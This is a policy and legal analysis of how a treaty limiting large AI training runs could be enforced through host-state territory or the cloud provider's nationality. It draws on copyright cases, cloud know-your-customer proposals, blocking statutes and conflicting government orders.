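Advanced AI chips can spread to new countries quickly, as Southeast Asia shows. In the 2023 census, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia were all in the Compute South, with nothing better than V100s. Tencent's planned lease in Indonesia and Moonshot's alleged training run in Thailand both involve the far newer GB300. Norway, where ByteDance now has access to B200s, had no AI chips at all in the census. Part of this change comes from the census method, which would have missed a smaller provider such as Nscale. But a 2025 update of the census, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, also found growth, with AI chips in 33 countries and training hardware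 in 24 of them, up from 17 two years earlier.

A move takes far less time where the chips are already running. Public cloud customers can choose a different region for each order. Distance hardly affects training, though it is a problem for services such as voice assistants, whose users notice a delay. Interviewees told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers outside the United States could usually train in American regions without a significant loss of performance. Nothing about the technology prevents American developers from training abroad.

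Moving the data is not much of an obstacle either. A 60-terabyte training text holds about 15 trillion words or word fragments at four bytes each, and sending it at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 hours. Sending an interim copy of the model adds some more hours, and the engineers would probably need several days to set up and test the new cluster.

The main difficulty is finding 20,000 free chips in one place. One interviewee complained that some regions have so few chips that only a limited number of customers can use them, or only smaller models can finish training in a reasonable time, even though the big cloud companies have given the impression of being "almost omnipotent". A customer of this size would normally have to negotiate a contract months ahead. A careful developer could do that before its first site came under threat, and pay for the second site as insurance.

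The fourth claim is therefore true of buildings but much less true of training runs. Members could make it truer by keeping advanced chips out of non-member states, but they would then rely on control over hardware as well as on territory.

### How copyright courts have located training

Courts have rarely had to decide where a training run takes place. They have come closest in copyright cases, because a country's copyright law generally covers only copying within its own territory, and training involves copying the data.

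The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the High Court in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty originally complained that Stability had copied its photographs to train the model. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that the model had been trained or developed in the United Kingdom. It abandoned the claim, and a related claim about its database did not proceed either, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap* adds that Stability showed that the training had happened in the United States.

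A British developer thus avoided a British ruling on its training because the work had taken place abroad. An AI agreement with a purely territorial rule would produce the same result. The case is weak authority for that rule, though, because Getty withdrew the claim and the judge never decided it. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the court expressly stated this in a later order. The parties also never fully argued what would follow if the engineers had worked in London and the chips had been in Virginia.

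In this case, Getty had to prove where the training took place, but the developer and its provider had the records. A territorial agreement would need to require providers to keep and disclose those records.

Getty's remaining copyright claim applied even if Stable Diffusion was trained outside the United Kingdom. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", and Getty argued that the weights were one because training the model in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim on November 4, 2025. She accepted that an intangible model could in principle be an imported "article". But according to a summary by the law firm CMS, she found that Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of Getty's photographs, so it could not be an infringing copy. Getty won only on narrow trade mark points about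 watermarks in the generated images.

In December 2025, the judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

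A victory for Getty might not achieve much. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the United Kingdom only when someone downloads the model. Customers who use the web version send their requests to servers abroad, where the weights stay. Stability could presumably stop offering the download and keep selling the web version. A ban on importing models that exceed an agreed training limit would likewise not stop customers from using those models on servers abroad.

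A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court decided a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society, over song lyrics. It held OpenAI legally responsible for its model's outputs, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. The court also treated lyrics the model had memorized as copies inside it, which is hard to reconcile with the London judge's view of Stable Diffusion. A claim about outputs does not depend on where the training took place, because reproducing the lyrics for users in Germany is enough.

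This gives a state some power over models from abroad, and the European Parliament has called for a broader version that ties copyright duties to the European market regardless of where the training happened. A remedy after training can be adequate for a copyright owner, who usually wants payment or an end to the copying. An agreement to limit training is meant to prevent the model from being created, so enforcement cannot wait for the outputs. Settling where the training happens is therefore more important for such an agreement than for copyright law.

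### The worked case under the territorial rule

If H stays outside the agreement, the run is not covered, because neither P nor M has to act on computing in another country. P could still choose to ban the rental under the nationality principle.

Even if D joined, its developer could keep its staff at home, rent computing power in H and download the finished weights without putting D in breach of its obligations. Companies from other member states could do the same. A territorial limit would then mostly change where large runs take place, and non-member states with spare chips would gain business. US companies might well run many of those data centers, since they operate 48% of the non-US projects, measured by investment, in the data of Richardson and colleagues, but the rule would disregard their nationality.

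If H is a member, the rule works much better. The run is illegal in H even though the customer and the provider are both foreign and neither D nor the developer has agreed to anything. H does not have to work out which subsidiary signed the contract or who owns that subsidiary. It can order the provider's local staff to close the account, and it can cut power to the data center if they refuse.

H would still have to act quickly, because the run passes the legal limit within two days. An inspector who visits once a month would probably arrive too late, so H would need to know about the contract in advance or monitor the cluster's activity continuously.

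Even a prompt shutdown may not end the run. If the developer has an interim copy abroad and a reserve contract for a similar cluster in a non-member state, it can resume there within days. If every other cluster of that size is in a member state or already full, the developer has to wait for someone to build a new one. A shutdown by H could therefore delay the run by a week or by more than a year, depending on which clusters are available to rent in other states.

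The agreement would need to include almost every state with a large cluster for rent, and to add other states as they build them. Some of these states would have a reason to refuse, because each state that joins makes the remaining non-members more valuable to developers, and the last few could charge the highest prices.

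## The nationality of the cloud provider

A state that stays out of an agreement may still depend on foreign companies to run its data centers. An agreement could use this dependence by requiring every provider to obey its home state's limit on training, wherever its machines are. The United Kingdom would then be responsible for a run on ByteDance's chips in Norway, because the provider, Nscale, is British, and State P would be responsible for the run in the worked case.

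The nationality principle permits such a rule, and some states already apply it to stored data. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States (through the CLOUD Act) and China can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they keep it. Ordering a company to halt a training run is a bigger step than ordering it to hand over data, but the legal basis is much the same.

### What a provider can do and what it cannot see

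Heim and colleagues describe four tasks a provider could perform for a regulator: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say about their work, and enforcing the rules. Providers could enforce rules against a whole account without new technology, because they already suspend customers who break their terms of service. They could also slow a job or withdraw some of its chips while officials investigate.

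The provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. If the chips in the worked case ran at peak speed throughout, they would perform 20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 150 times the banned amount. Customers can hardly falsify this figure. Data on chip utilization would bring the estimate closer to the 6 × 10^25 FLOP that the developer uses.

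A customer's total compute use includes experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, and can be two to four times what the final run used. A provider that reported every customer above 10^24 FLOP would therefore report some who had broken no rule.

A provider can often recognize a large training run without seeing the customer's code or data, because the chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange little data with the internet. A customer could disguise this pattern, though doing so would probably slow the run. A provider could not normally check which data went into a model or whether the model passed a safety test. This matters less for an agreement that limits computing than for one that restricts training data.

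Confidential computing, which some newer chips support, can keep a customer's work secret from the provider and still prove selected facts about it. A developer might one day use it to prove that a run stayed below the limit. According to Heim and colleagues, researchers have done less work on such proofs for training than for finished models.

### Know-your-customer rules for computing

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains how a government could use cloud providers to oversee frontier AI. Microsoft and some researchers had already suggested copying the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. Egan and Heim preferred this approach to controlling chip sales alone because a provider can shut off rented capacity at any time, while a state cannot take back an exported chip.

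Under their scheme, a customer approaching a set amount of computing would have to prove its identity and name its directors and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would ask what the computing is for, find out whether the customer is subletting it, and report high-risk cases to the government. Such a check on Spring, the Singaporean company that signed for the chips in Norway, should lead to ByteDance.

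The proposed threshold was roughly the amount of computing that trained GPT-4, with warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of it. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, these warnings would come very late, because the developer in the worked case would reach 80% after 28 hours and the limit seven hours later. The provider would do better to check before it signs the contract. It normally has time, because customers usually have to negotiate orders of this size with a sales team.

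The history of banking suggests that such duties have little effect without penalties. US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but more customers also began to evade the rules, some by splitting large transactions to stay below the reporting threshold of $10,000 a day. A developer could similarly split its computing among several providers. The providers could detect this by comparing their records, although Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share.

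### The US proposal of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The identity check would also have covered beneficial owners, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

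A provider would have had to report a training run if it had "knowledge" of it. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included awareness that a run was highly probable, and that the government could infer this awareness from willful blindness. A provider that rented out 20,000 connected chips therefore could not easily have defended itself by saying it never looked at the customer's code.

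The proposal left the technical definition of a large model to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The executive order behind it used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The run in the worked case, at 6 × 10^25 operations, would have fallen below that threshold, but the same chips working with 8-bit numbers would have exceeded it.

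The proposal was also mainly a reporting scheme. The Secretary could have restricted some foreign customers, but only in response to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later.

The proposal appears never to have taken effect. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final rule for it, but this is weak evidence because the page is an automatic index. The proposal imposed no immediate duties, and the department accepted comments until April 29, 2024, as Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* reported. Its two halves rested on different presidential orders, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Executive Order 13984 of January 2021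 called for customer identification, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added records of foreign training runs. A later order revoked 14110 on January 20, 2025. A March 2026 Federal Register notice mentions this revocation but lists 13984 without noting any revocation, so the legal basis for customer identification seems to survive.

The November 2026 US rule on remote access affects some of the same customers, but by controlling the chips, not through the provider's nationality.

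### How much computing foreign providers control

A nationality rule covers a run only if the provider comes from a member state. To estimate how much computing each country's companies control, Richardson and colleagues asked an AI search engine the same question about each of 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of recorded investment. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

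The researchers treated well-known data center and cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and Equinix, as operators by default. They then checked each case and excluded companies that had supplied only money or hardware. They used investment as a proxy for computing capacity because most projects do not publish how many chips they have.

| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
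|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China (at home or abroad) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host state, other than China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign state | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

*Rounded figures from Richardson and colleagues. Columns may not add up to 100%.*

US companies run less than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment. Their projects are on average about four times as large as the others, measured by recorded spending. Some operators are unidentified, so the US share of investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them is American, to 84%, if all of them are.

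Investment is a rough proxy because construction costs vary between countries, bulk buyers get discounts, and many projects do not publish a figure. Missing figures may partly explain why the investment figure for other foreign operators is zero even though they have 12% of projects. Public information on China is especially limited, so the study probably understates the presence of Chinese companies.

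Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share over which the US government may have legal authority to about 76%. Epoch AI's newer figures for AI chips put 72% in the United States and about 18% in countries other than the United States and China. If US companies operate 56% of that 18%, the US total is about 82%, even counting none in China.

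For an agreement that includes both countries, the chips it would not cover matter more. Under the territorial rule, the chips in other countries were enough for about 150 simultaneous runs like the one in the worked case. If the agreement also covered US providers abroad, the remaining chips would be enough for roughly 30 to 70, depending on who operates the unidentified AI projects. That would still leave a developer plenty of choice. The market has also changed since 2024. ByteDance and Tencent, for example, both turned to Nscale, which is not American.

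### Who counts as the provider

The rule is easy to apply when one company runs the machines, rents them out and has all its offices in its home state. Other arrangements need more careful drafting.

A reseller can hide the developer's identity. Suppose the provider in P sells capacity to a reseller in a non-member state, which resells it to the developer. The provider can still see one large job on its machines and stop it, but the only customer it knows is the reseller. The US proposal, as BIS announced, addressed this by requiring foreign resellers to identify their customers too. P has no direct authority over a foreign reseller, but it can order its own provider to drop any reseller that refuses to name its customers. If the reseller is from P and a non-member company runs the machines, P can have the developer's account closed, but the developer can then buy directly from that company.

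A landlord that supplies only the building, power and cooling has no records of its tenant's customers and cannot suspend just one of them. An order from P to the landlord would be useful mainly if the tenant used the whole hall for one banned run. A nationality rule should therefore apply first to the company that controls access to the chips. This distinction also affects the 48% figure, because the study counts Equinix as an operator even though it mainly rents space and power to other companies. The published totals do not show how much of the American share belongs to landlords.

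A joint venture may have two home states, or its formal home state may be the wrong one. If companies from P and H set up a venture in H, the usual test of incorporation makes it a company of H, even if the partner from P provides the engineers and software. A test based on ownership would include more ventures. The US definition of a beneficial owner that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. If an agreement applied the same test to companies, a venture with equal partners would have both P and H as home states. P's order would still work only if the partner from P could suspend accounts. If only the local partner's staff could do that, the partner from P could withdraw its engineers and support, but that might not stop a 90-day run in time.

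A provider can also change its nationality. Heim and colleagues expect that some states might attract AI business with light regulation, much as Ireland drew multinational companies with low taxes. If the rule depended only on incorporation, the provider could move its registered office to such a state and leave its managers in P. An agreement could prevent this by covering any provider that has its registered office, headquarters or ultimate parent in a member state. To escape the agreement, the provider would then have to move its leadership as well, or sell its foreign data centers to an outside buyer. Either would take time, but a company that earns most of its money from customers like the developer might think it worthwhile.

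The rule fails completely if a developer from D buys its own machines and runs them in H, because P then has no provider to give orders to. The chips in the worked case would cost about $625 million, which is too much for many developers but not for the richest.

If a company from P is both provider and developer, P can regulate it but may have trouble trusting its reports. Google trains models in its own data centers, and other developers have close financial ties to their providers. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its training internal use. They also warn that linked companies have strong incentives to collude on false reports, and recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections.

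### The worked case under the provider rule

P is a member, so it must forbid its provider from supplying the run, even though the site and the customer are both outside the agreement. This is a clear advantage over the territorial rule, under which no state had to act.

P can also act earlier than an inspector at the site. The contract shows that the customer could exceed the limit about 150 times over, and the provider can refuse it before any chip starts work. But the contract alone does not prove that the customer plans a banned run, because a company might rent the same cluster to serve a finished model to its users. The provider would have to ask for a declaration and then check the chips' activity against it.

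If the provider discovers the run late, it can suspend the account from its head office. The developer then loses any interim copies of the model stored beside the chips. As with a shutdown by H, however, the developer can resume training on another cluster if it has already sent a copy elsewhere.

Switching provider would probably be technically easy. Many providers rent out the same Nvidia chips, so the developer's software should need little change. Google's own chips are an exception, because software written for them may need substantial work to run well on Nvidia's. Finding 20,000 available chips is harder, as it was under the territorial rule. The easiest course is to sign with a provider from a non-member state from the start.

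How much the developer loses depends on which state P is. Richardson and colleagues find that the market for rented computing is highly concentrated in Amazon, Microsoft and Google, followed by Alibaba and Tencent. If the United States and China both enforced the rule, the developer would lose access to all five and might have to wait or pay more. If P were a smaller state with one medium-sized provider, the developer would lose very little.

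The developer may be able to continue the run in the same building under a new provider. If the current provider leases the chips from another company, that company could end the lease and rent the same machines to a provider from H. The run could then resume from its latest copy. P can forbid its provider from selling or handing over equipment for this purpose, but it cannot give that order to a foreign chip owner.

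Members could make switching harder by refusing to sell advanced chips to providers from states outside the agreement. Heim and colleagues discuss a similar "club approach", in which countries get the best chips only if they adopt the common rules. This approach depends on the members keeping their lead in chipmaking, and it would not affect chips that non-member providers already own.

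## When the host state and the provider's state give conflicting orders

P can order its provider to stop the run, but H may want it to continue. H earns income from the rental and perhaps gains better relations with D, and as a non-member it has made no commitment to limit training. If H orders the provider to keep the chips running, the provider cannot obey both governments.

The host state and the provider's state are in true conflict when obeying one means breaking the law of the other. Most overlaps between two states' laws are milder. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), London reinsurers facing a US antitrust suit argued that British law allowed what they had done. The US Supreme Court found no conflict, by five votes to four, because British law did not require the conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both states by refraining from it.

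By this test, H does not create a conflict merely by allowing the run, because no law in H punishes the provider for stopping. The developer might sue for breach of contract, but a careful provider will have a clause that lets it suspend service when a government with authority over it demands that. A conflict arises once H makes it illegal to cut the developer off.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

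The best-developed example concerns stored emails. In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant to Microsoft for a customer's account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on its servers in Dublin. Its American staff could have retrieved them remotely.

The dispute was about where such a search takes place. The government said it would happen in the United States, where Microsoft would disclose the emails, while Microsoft said it would happen in Ireland, where the emails were stored. A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. It reasoned that the statute behind the warrant protected customers' privacy, and that the intrusion would occur where Microsoft seized the emails. Closing a developer's account raises the same question, because a manager gives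 the command in one country and the chips stop in another.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. The CLOUD Act, which became law in March, requires providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Congress thus replaced the data's location with the provider's control over it as the connecting factor. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court dismissed the old case as moot without answering the question.

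Microsoft probably never faced a true conflict. Ireland told the Supreme Court that it would gladly consider a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States, and no court found that Irish law forbade the disclosure. European law has since made a conflict more likely. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The article leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for a transfer, including a narrow exception for important reasons of public interest, so an American order does not always force a provider to break European law. Without such a ground, the provider risks a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies, and punishment for contempt in the United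 States if it refuses.

Article 48 would rarely protect a training run from an order to stop. It covers the transfer and disclosure of personal data, and P can have an account closed without receiving any such data. The article might matter if P also demanded the training data or the names of the engineers as evidence.

Under the CLOUD Act's procedure for conflicts, a provider has 14 days to ask a US court to cancel or modify an order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. To qualify, a government must have an executive agreement on data with the United States and give providers a similar right to object. The judge can grant the request only if disclosure would actually break the foreign law and the interests of justice favor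 the provider. The judge must weigh, among other things, both governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the information another way. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but normally does not have to hand it over.

This interim rule works for emails, where delay does little harm, but it would work badly for training. If the provider could keep the run going while it considered an objection, the cluster in the worked case would perform almost 10^25 FLOP in 14 days, nearly ten times the banned amount. An interim rule for training should require the provider to pause the run and preserve the latest copy of the weights, so that a developer that won its case could resume where it left off.

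### Comity, compulsion and blocking statutes

Executive agreements prevent the conflict by having each government remove the legal barriers that would stop its providers from answering the other's orders directly. The first two US agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in October 2022 and January 2024. They cover data for criminal investigations, but states could write a similar agreement about orders to suspend computing.

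Without an agreement, courts can turn to comity, the respect they show for other states' laws and interests. US judges compare each state's interests and its ties to the conduct, and they tend to favor their own state. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), for example, the Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence to foreign courts did not prevent an American court from ordering a French company to supply it. A judge in P would probably also be reluctant to put H's rental income above a ban that P had adopted to prevent a catastrophe.

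A second tool, the foreign-compulsion defense, protects a company that broke one state's law because another state forced it to. In 1970, a federal court in Delaware accepted this defense from oil companies accused of boycotting a refiner, because Venezuela's government had forbidden them to supply it. The defense requires real compulsion, so a government's permission or encouragement is not enough.

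The 1987 edition of the Restatement turns this idea into a limit on governments by providing that a state should generally not forbid anyone to do something in another state that the other state's law requires. This seems to favor H, whose law requires the provider to keep the servers running in H. But P can reply that it is only regulating what managers do at their desks in P. The outcome depends on which act the judge considers relevant, as it did with the emails in Dublin.

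Governments can also create a conflict on purpose by passing a blocking statute, which forbids companies from complying with certain foreign laws. The EU adopted one in 1996 against US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran. The EU statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, so it could apply to a foreign limit on AI training only if the EU added that limit to the annex.

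The EU's Court of Justice considered a cut-off under this statute in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). The German telecoms company had ended an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts soon after the US sanctions returned. About half of its parent group's revenue came from the United States. The Court held that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company acted to comply with the US sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. If it cannot, the national court can annul the termination, but must consider whether the company's losses would be disproportionate. A cloud provider that dropped a developer soon after an order from P could similarly have to prove that it was not complying with that order.

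China's Ministry of Commerce issued its first blocking order on May 2, 2026, to protect five refineries that the United States had sanctioned over Iranian oil. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes a "genuine two-way compliance conflict" for banks and insurers with operations in China. US law requires them to cut off the refineries, and Chinese law penalizes them for doing so.

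Regulations that China adopted in April 2026 apply to any foreign measure, not just sanctions, that officials find to be an improper use of jurisdiction. In deciding this, officials consider whether the regulated conduct has an appropriate link to the foreign state, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. After such a finding, nobody may implement the measure or help others implement it, and Chinese companies harmed by someone's compliance can sue for damages. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) suggests that they could sue over conduct outside China. China first used the regulations about a month after adopting them, when it barred everyone in the country from assisting an EU subsidy investigation into Nuctech, a maker of security scanners.

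D, like H, could therefore create a conflict. If D had similar regulations, its developer could sue the provider in D's courts for obeying P. The threat would matter mainly to providers with customers, staff or property in D. In two Chinese lawsuits over US sanctions, which Morrison Foerster describes as still pending, the plaintiff is claiming about $40 million from the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks.

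### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In 2025, Microsoft cut off an Indian customer because of foreign law. On July 18, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13%. On July 22, Microsoft halted its services to Nayara, and employees' Outlook and Teams accounts stopped working, according to The Star's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (2025). Nayara said Microsoft had neither warned nor consulted it, and had also blocked access to Nayara's own data.

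Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). The court issued notice to Microsoft on July 28. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to Nayara's account in WorldECR (2025). Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). Nayara then withdrew its petition, with permission to return to court if the problem recurred (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*).

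The court never decided whether the EU sanctions justified the suspension, and it is unclear whether the lawsuit, the talks with the EU or both led Microsoft to restore the services. The dispute may not have been a true conflict between two states' orders, because Nayara relied on its contract and there is no sign that an Indian law or order required Microsoft to keep serving it. An injunction would have been such an order, but Microsoft restored the services before the court could rule on one.

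The pressure to cut off Nayara came from the EU, where neither Microsoft nor Nayara is based. A state can apparently interrupt a cloud service without being home to the provider or the data center, if the provider does enough business there. In the worked case, M might have similar influence over a provider from P.

India also had more reason to protect Nayara than H has to protect the foreign developer in the worked case. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global, while H gets only rent from the developer.

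The interruption lasted eight days. That is a serious problem for a refinery that needs its email, but a training run with a saved copy would finish on day 98 instead of day 90. To limit training, P would have to keep its order in force through weeks of lawsuits and diplomatic complaints. Providers may also resist such orders. Microsoft has promised to go to court if it is ordered to suspend its European cloud operations, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. Such orders have been rare and narrow so far, as Lawfare notes, so there is little evidence of how long one would stay in force.

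### Data embassies and other agreements made in advance

States can avoid some conflicts by agreeing beforehand whose law applies inside a data center. Estonia and Luxembourg did so in 2017 for a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in case of a cyberattack or invasion at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the site without Estonia's permission, and Luxembourg's courts cannot have the equipment searched or seized. The two governments needed a treaty for these protections because an ordinary server hall does not have the immunity of a diplomatic mission.

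Saudi Arabia proposed to offer similar terms more widely, and to private customers as well as governments. Its telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025, with three kinds of hub:

- In a **private hub**, a foreign government uses a data center exclusively for itself, under its own law and with privileges set by a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- In an **extended hub**, a company runs the data center under an agreement with the foreign government, whose law applies to the services there.
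- In a **virtual hub**, a provider serves customers whose content is subject to the law of a designated foreign state. Courts in that state can issue orders about the content, and Saudi courts help to enforce them.

If H adopted such a law and designated P as the foreign state, an order from P to stop the run would also have force in H, and H's courts would have to help enforce it. The virtual hub is the closest fit for rented computing, but its rules concern customers' content. A treaty on AI training would need to say explicitly that these rules also cover the use of the chips.

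The same arrangement could undermine an agreement if H is a member and D is not. D could set up a hub in H and train there under its own law. If that hub had the protections of Estonia's data embassy, H could not let inspectors in without D's consent, even though the chips would be in a member state. The agreement should therefore forbid members to grant this immunity to large AI clusters, or allow it only if inspectors keep their access.

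The United States and the United Arab Emirates chose a different arrangement for the large AI campus in Abu Dhabi that they announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate the data centers. The Emirates also promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, including on the diversion of US technology. Closer rules make conflicting orders less likely, but they do not settle which state prevails if the two states' policies diverge again. The American operators would then probably control the accounts, while the Emirates would still control the site.

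### How host states responded to the US rule

The US rule of November 2026 is a recent test of whether host states will order providers to defy a foreign limit. It requires licences for remote access by Chinese customers and restricts chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

Singapore's ministries said they "do not condone" companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore did not tell its companies to ignore the rule, but its ministries asked Washington about "trusted access" for them. A Thai vice minister said Thailand did not want to become a transshipment hub and would look more closely at data centers, as Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies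 about its effects.

Malaysia's response was less uniform. On November 18, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also wanted the United States to clarify what the rule meant for services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that two weeks later he told parliament Malaysia could not enforce the rule without American records of who was importing the chips. A host state may therefore be willing to help but lack the information it needs.

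Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim would accept US conditions on American companies in Malaysia but not similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about chips made in Malaysia, not rented computing, so the statement is only indirect evidence. It suggests that a host may tolerate P's orders to a company from P more readily than foreign rules for everyone on its soil. On December 6, he said that Malaysia was still negotiating and seeking a common position among Southeast Asian countries, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

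None of these four governments is reported to have ordered a data center to keep serving Chinese customers, so the rule seems to have produced overlap and complaints but no conflict with a host state so far. The hosts may have kept quiet because they need American chips. The United States could also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements, as Stan (2026) explained in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A host state might be more willing to give a conflicting order if the provider's state had little to withhold.

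China, the developers' home, objected most strongly. Its foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists. Neither ministry announced a blocking order in these statements, but China has had the legal tools to issue one since at least April.

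### Two orders for one cluster

In the worked case, suppose that on day 7 P orders the provider to stop the run, and the next morning H orders it to continue. P can act faster, because the provider's managers can revoke the developer's access within minutes.

H can try to undo this by seizing the data center, disconnecting it from the provider's head office and telling the local staff to give the developer a new account. Whether that works depends on how the provider built its system. If the software that manages accounts runs in P, the local staff may need days or weeks to replace it. If the provider's subsidiary in H can run the site alone, the developer might be back at work the same day. H could prepare by requiring every foreign provider to have such a subsidiary before it opens a data center.

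The provider also has to compare the penalties. The run uses 43.2 million chip-hours, so at an assumed price of $2 each, the contract is worth about $86 million. By day 7 the provider has earned less than $7 million of that, and it would lose the other $80 million by obeying P. H could also threaten to take the chips, which are worth $625 million. P would have to threaten something worse, and prison for the managers who live in P might be enough. But a provider that does most of its business in H might move those managers out of P rather than obey.

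No court is certain to settle the matter. Judges in P would apply P's ban, and judges in H would apply H's order. The International Court of Justice could decide between the two states only if both consented.

### What priority rule a treaty could contain

A treaty could say in advance whose order prevails. There are three fairly simple options:

| Priority rule | If H is a member | If H is not a member |
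|---|---|---|
| The host state prevails | H has the last word, even if P believes the run is illegal | H can protect any run on its soil |
| The provider state prevails | P can stop the run, but it can also keep a run going that H wants to stop | P's provider must stop, whatever H orders |
| Any order to stop prevails | Either P or H can stop the run, and neither can order it to continue | P's provider must stop, whatever H orders |

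The third rule best fits the purpose of the agreement, because a run would need the approval of every member with power over it. Two members would presumably disagree mostly about facts, since both have accepted the same limit. For example, P might count operations in 8-bit format while H counts them in 16-bit format, or P might think a cluster is training a new model when it is serving a finished one.

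A member could use the rule to harass a rival's companies. A treaty could reduce this risk by setting a short deadline for a technical body to review orders and by requiring compensation for mistaken ones. At the assumed price, pausing the whole cluster for a week costs about $6.7 million in rent, which is modest for a state that makes an error but large enough to discourage frivolous orders.

No priority rule can bind the host state if it does not join the treaty, but the treaty can still determine how the provider's state treats its own provider. The most important choice is whether the provider's state accepts the foreign-compulsion defense. If it does, the host state can defeat that state's ban with a one-sentence law requiring every training run on its soil to continue, and non-members would have a strong reason to pass such laws to attract business.

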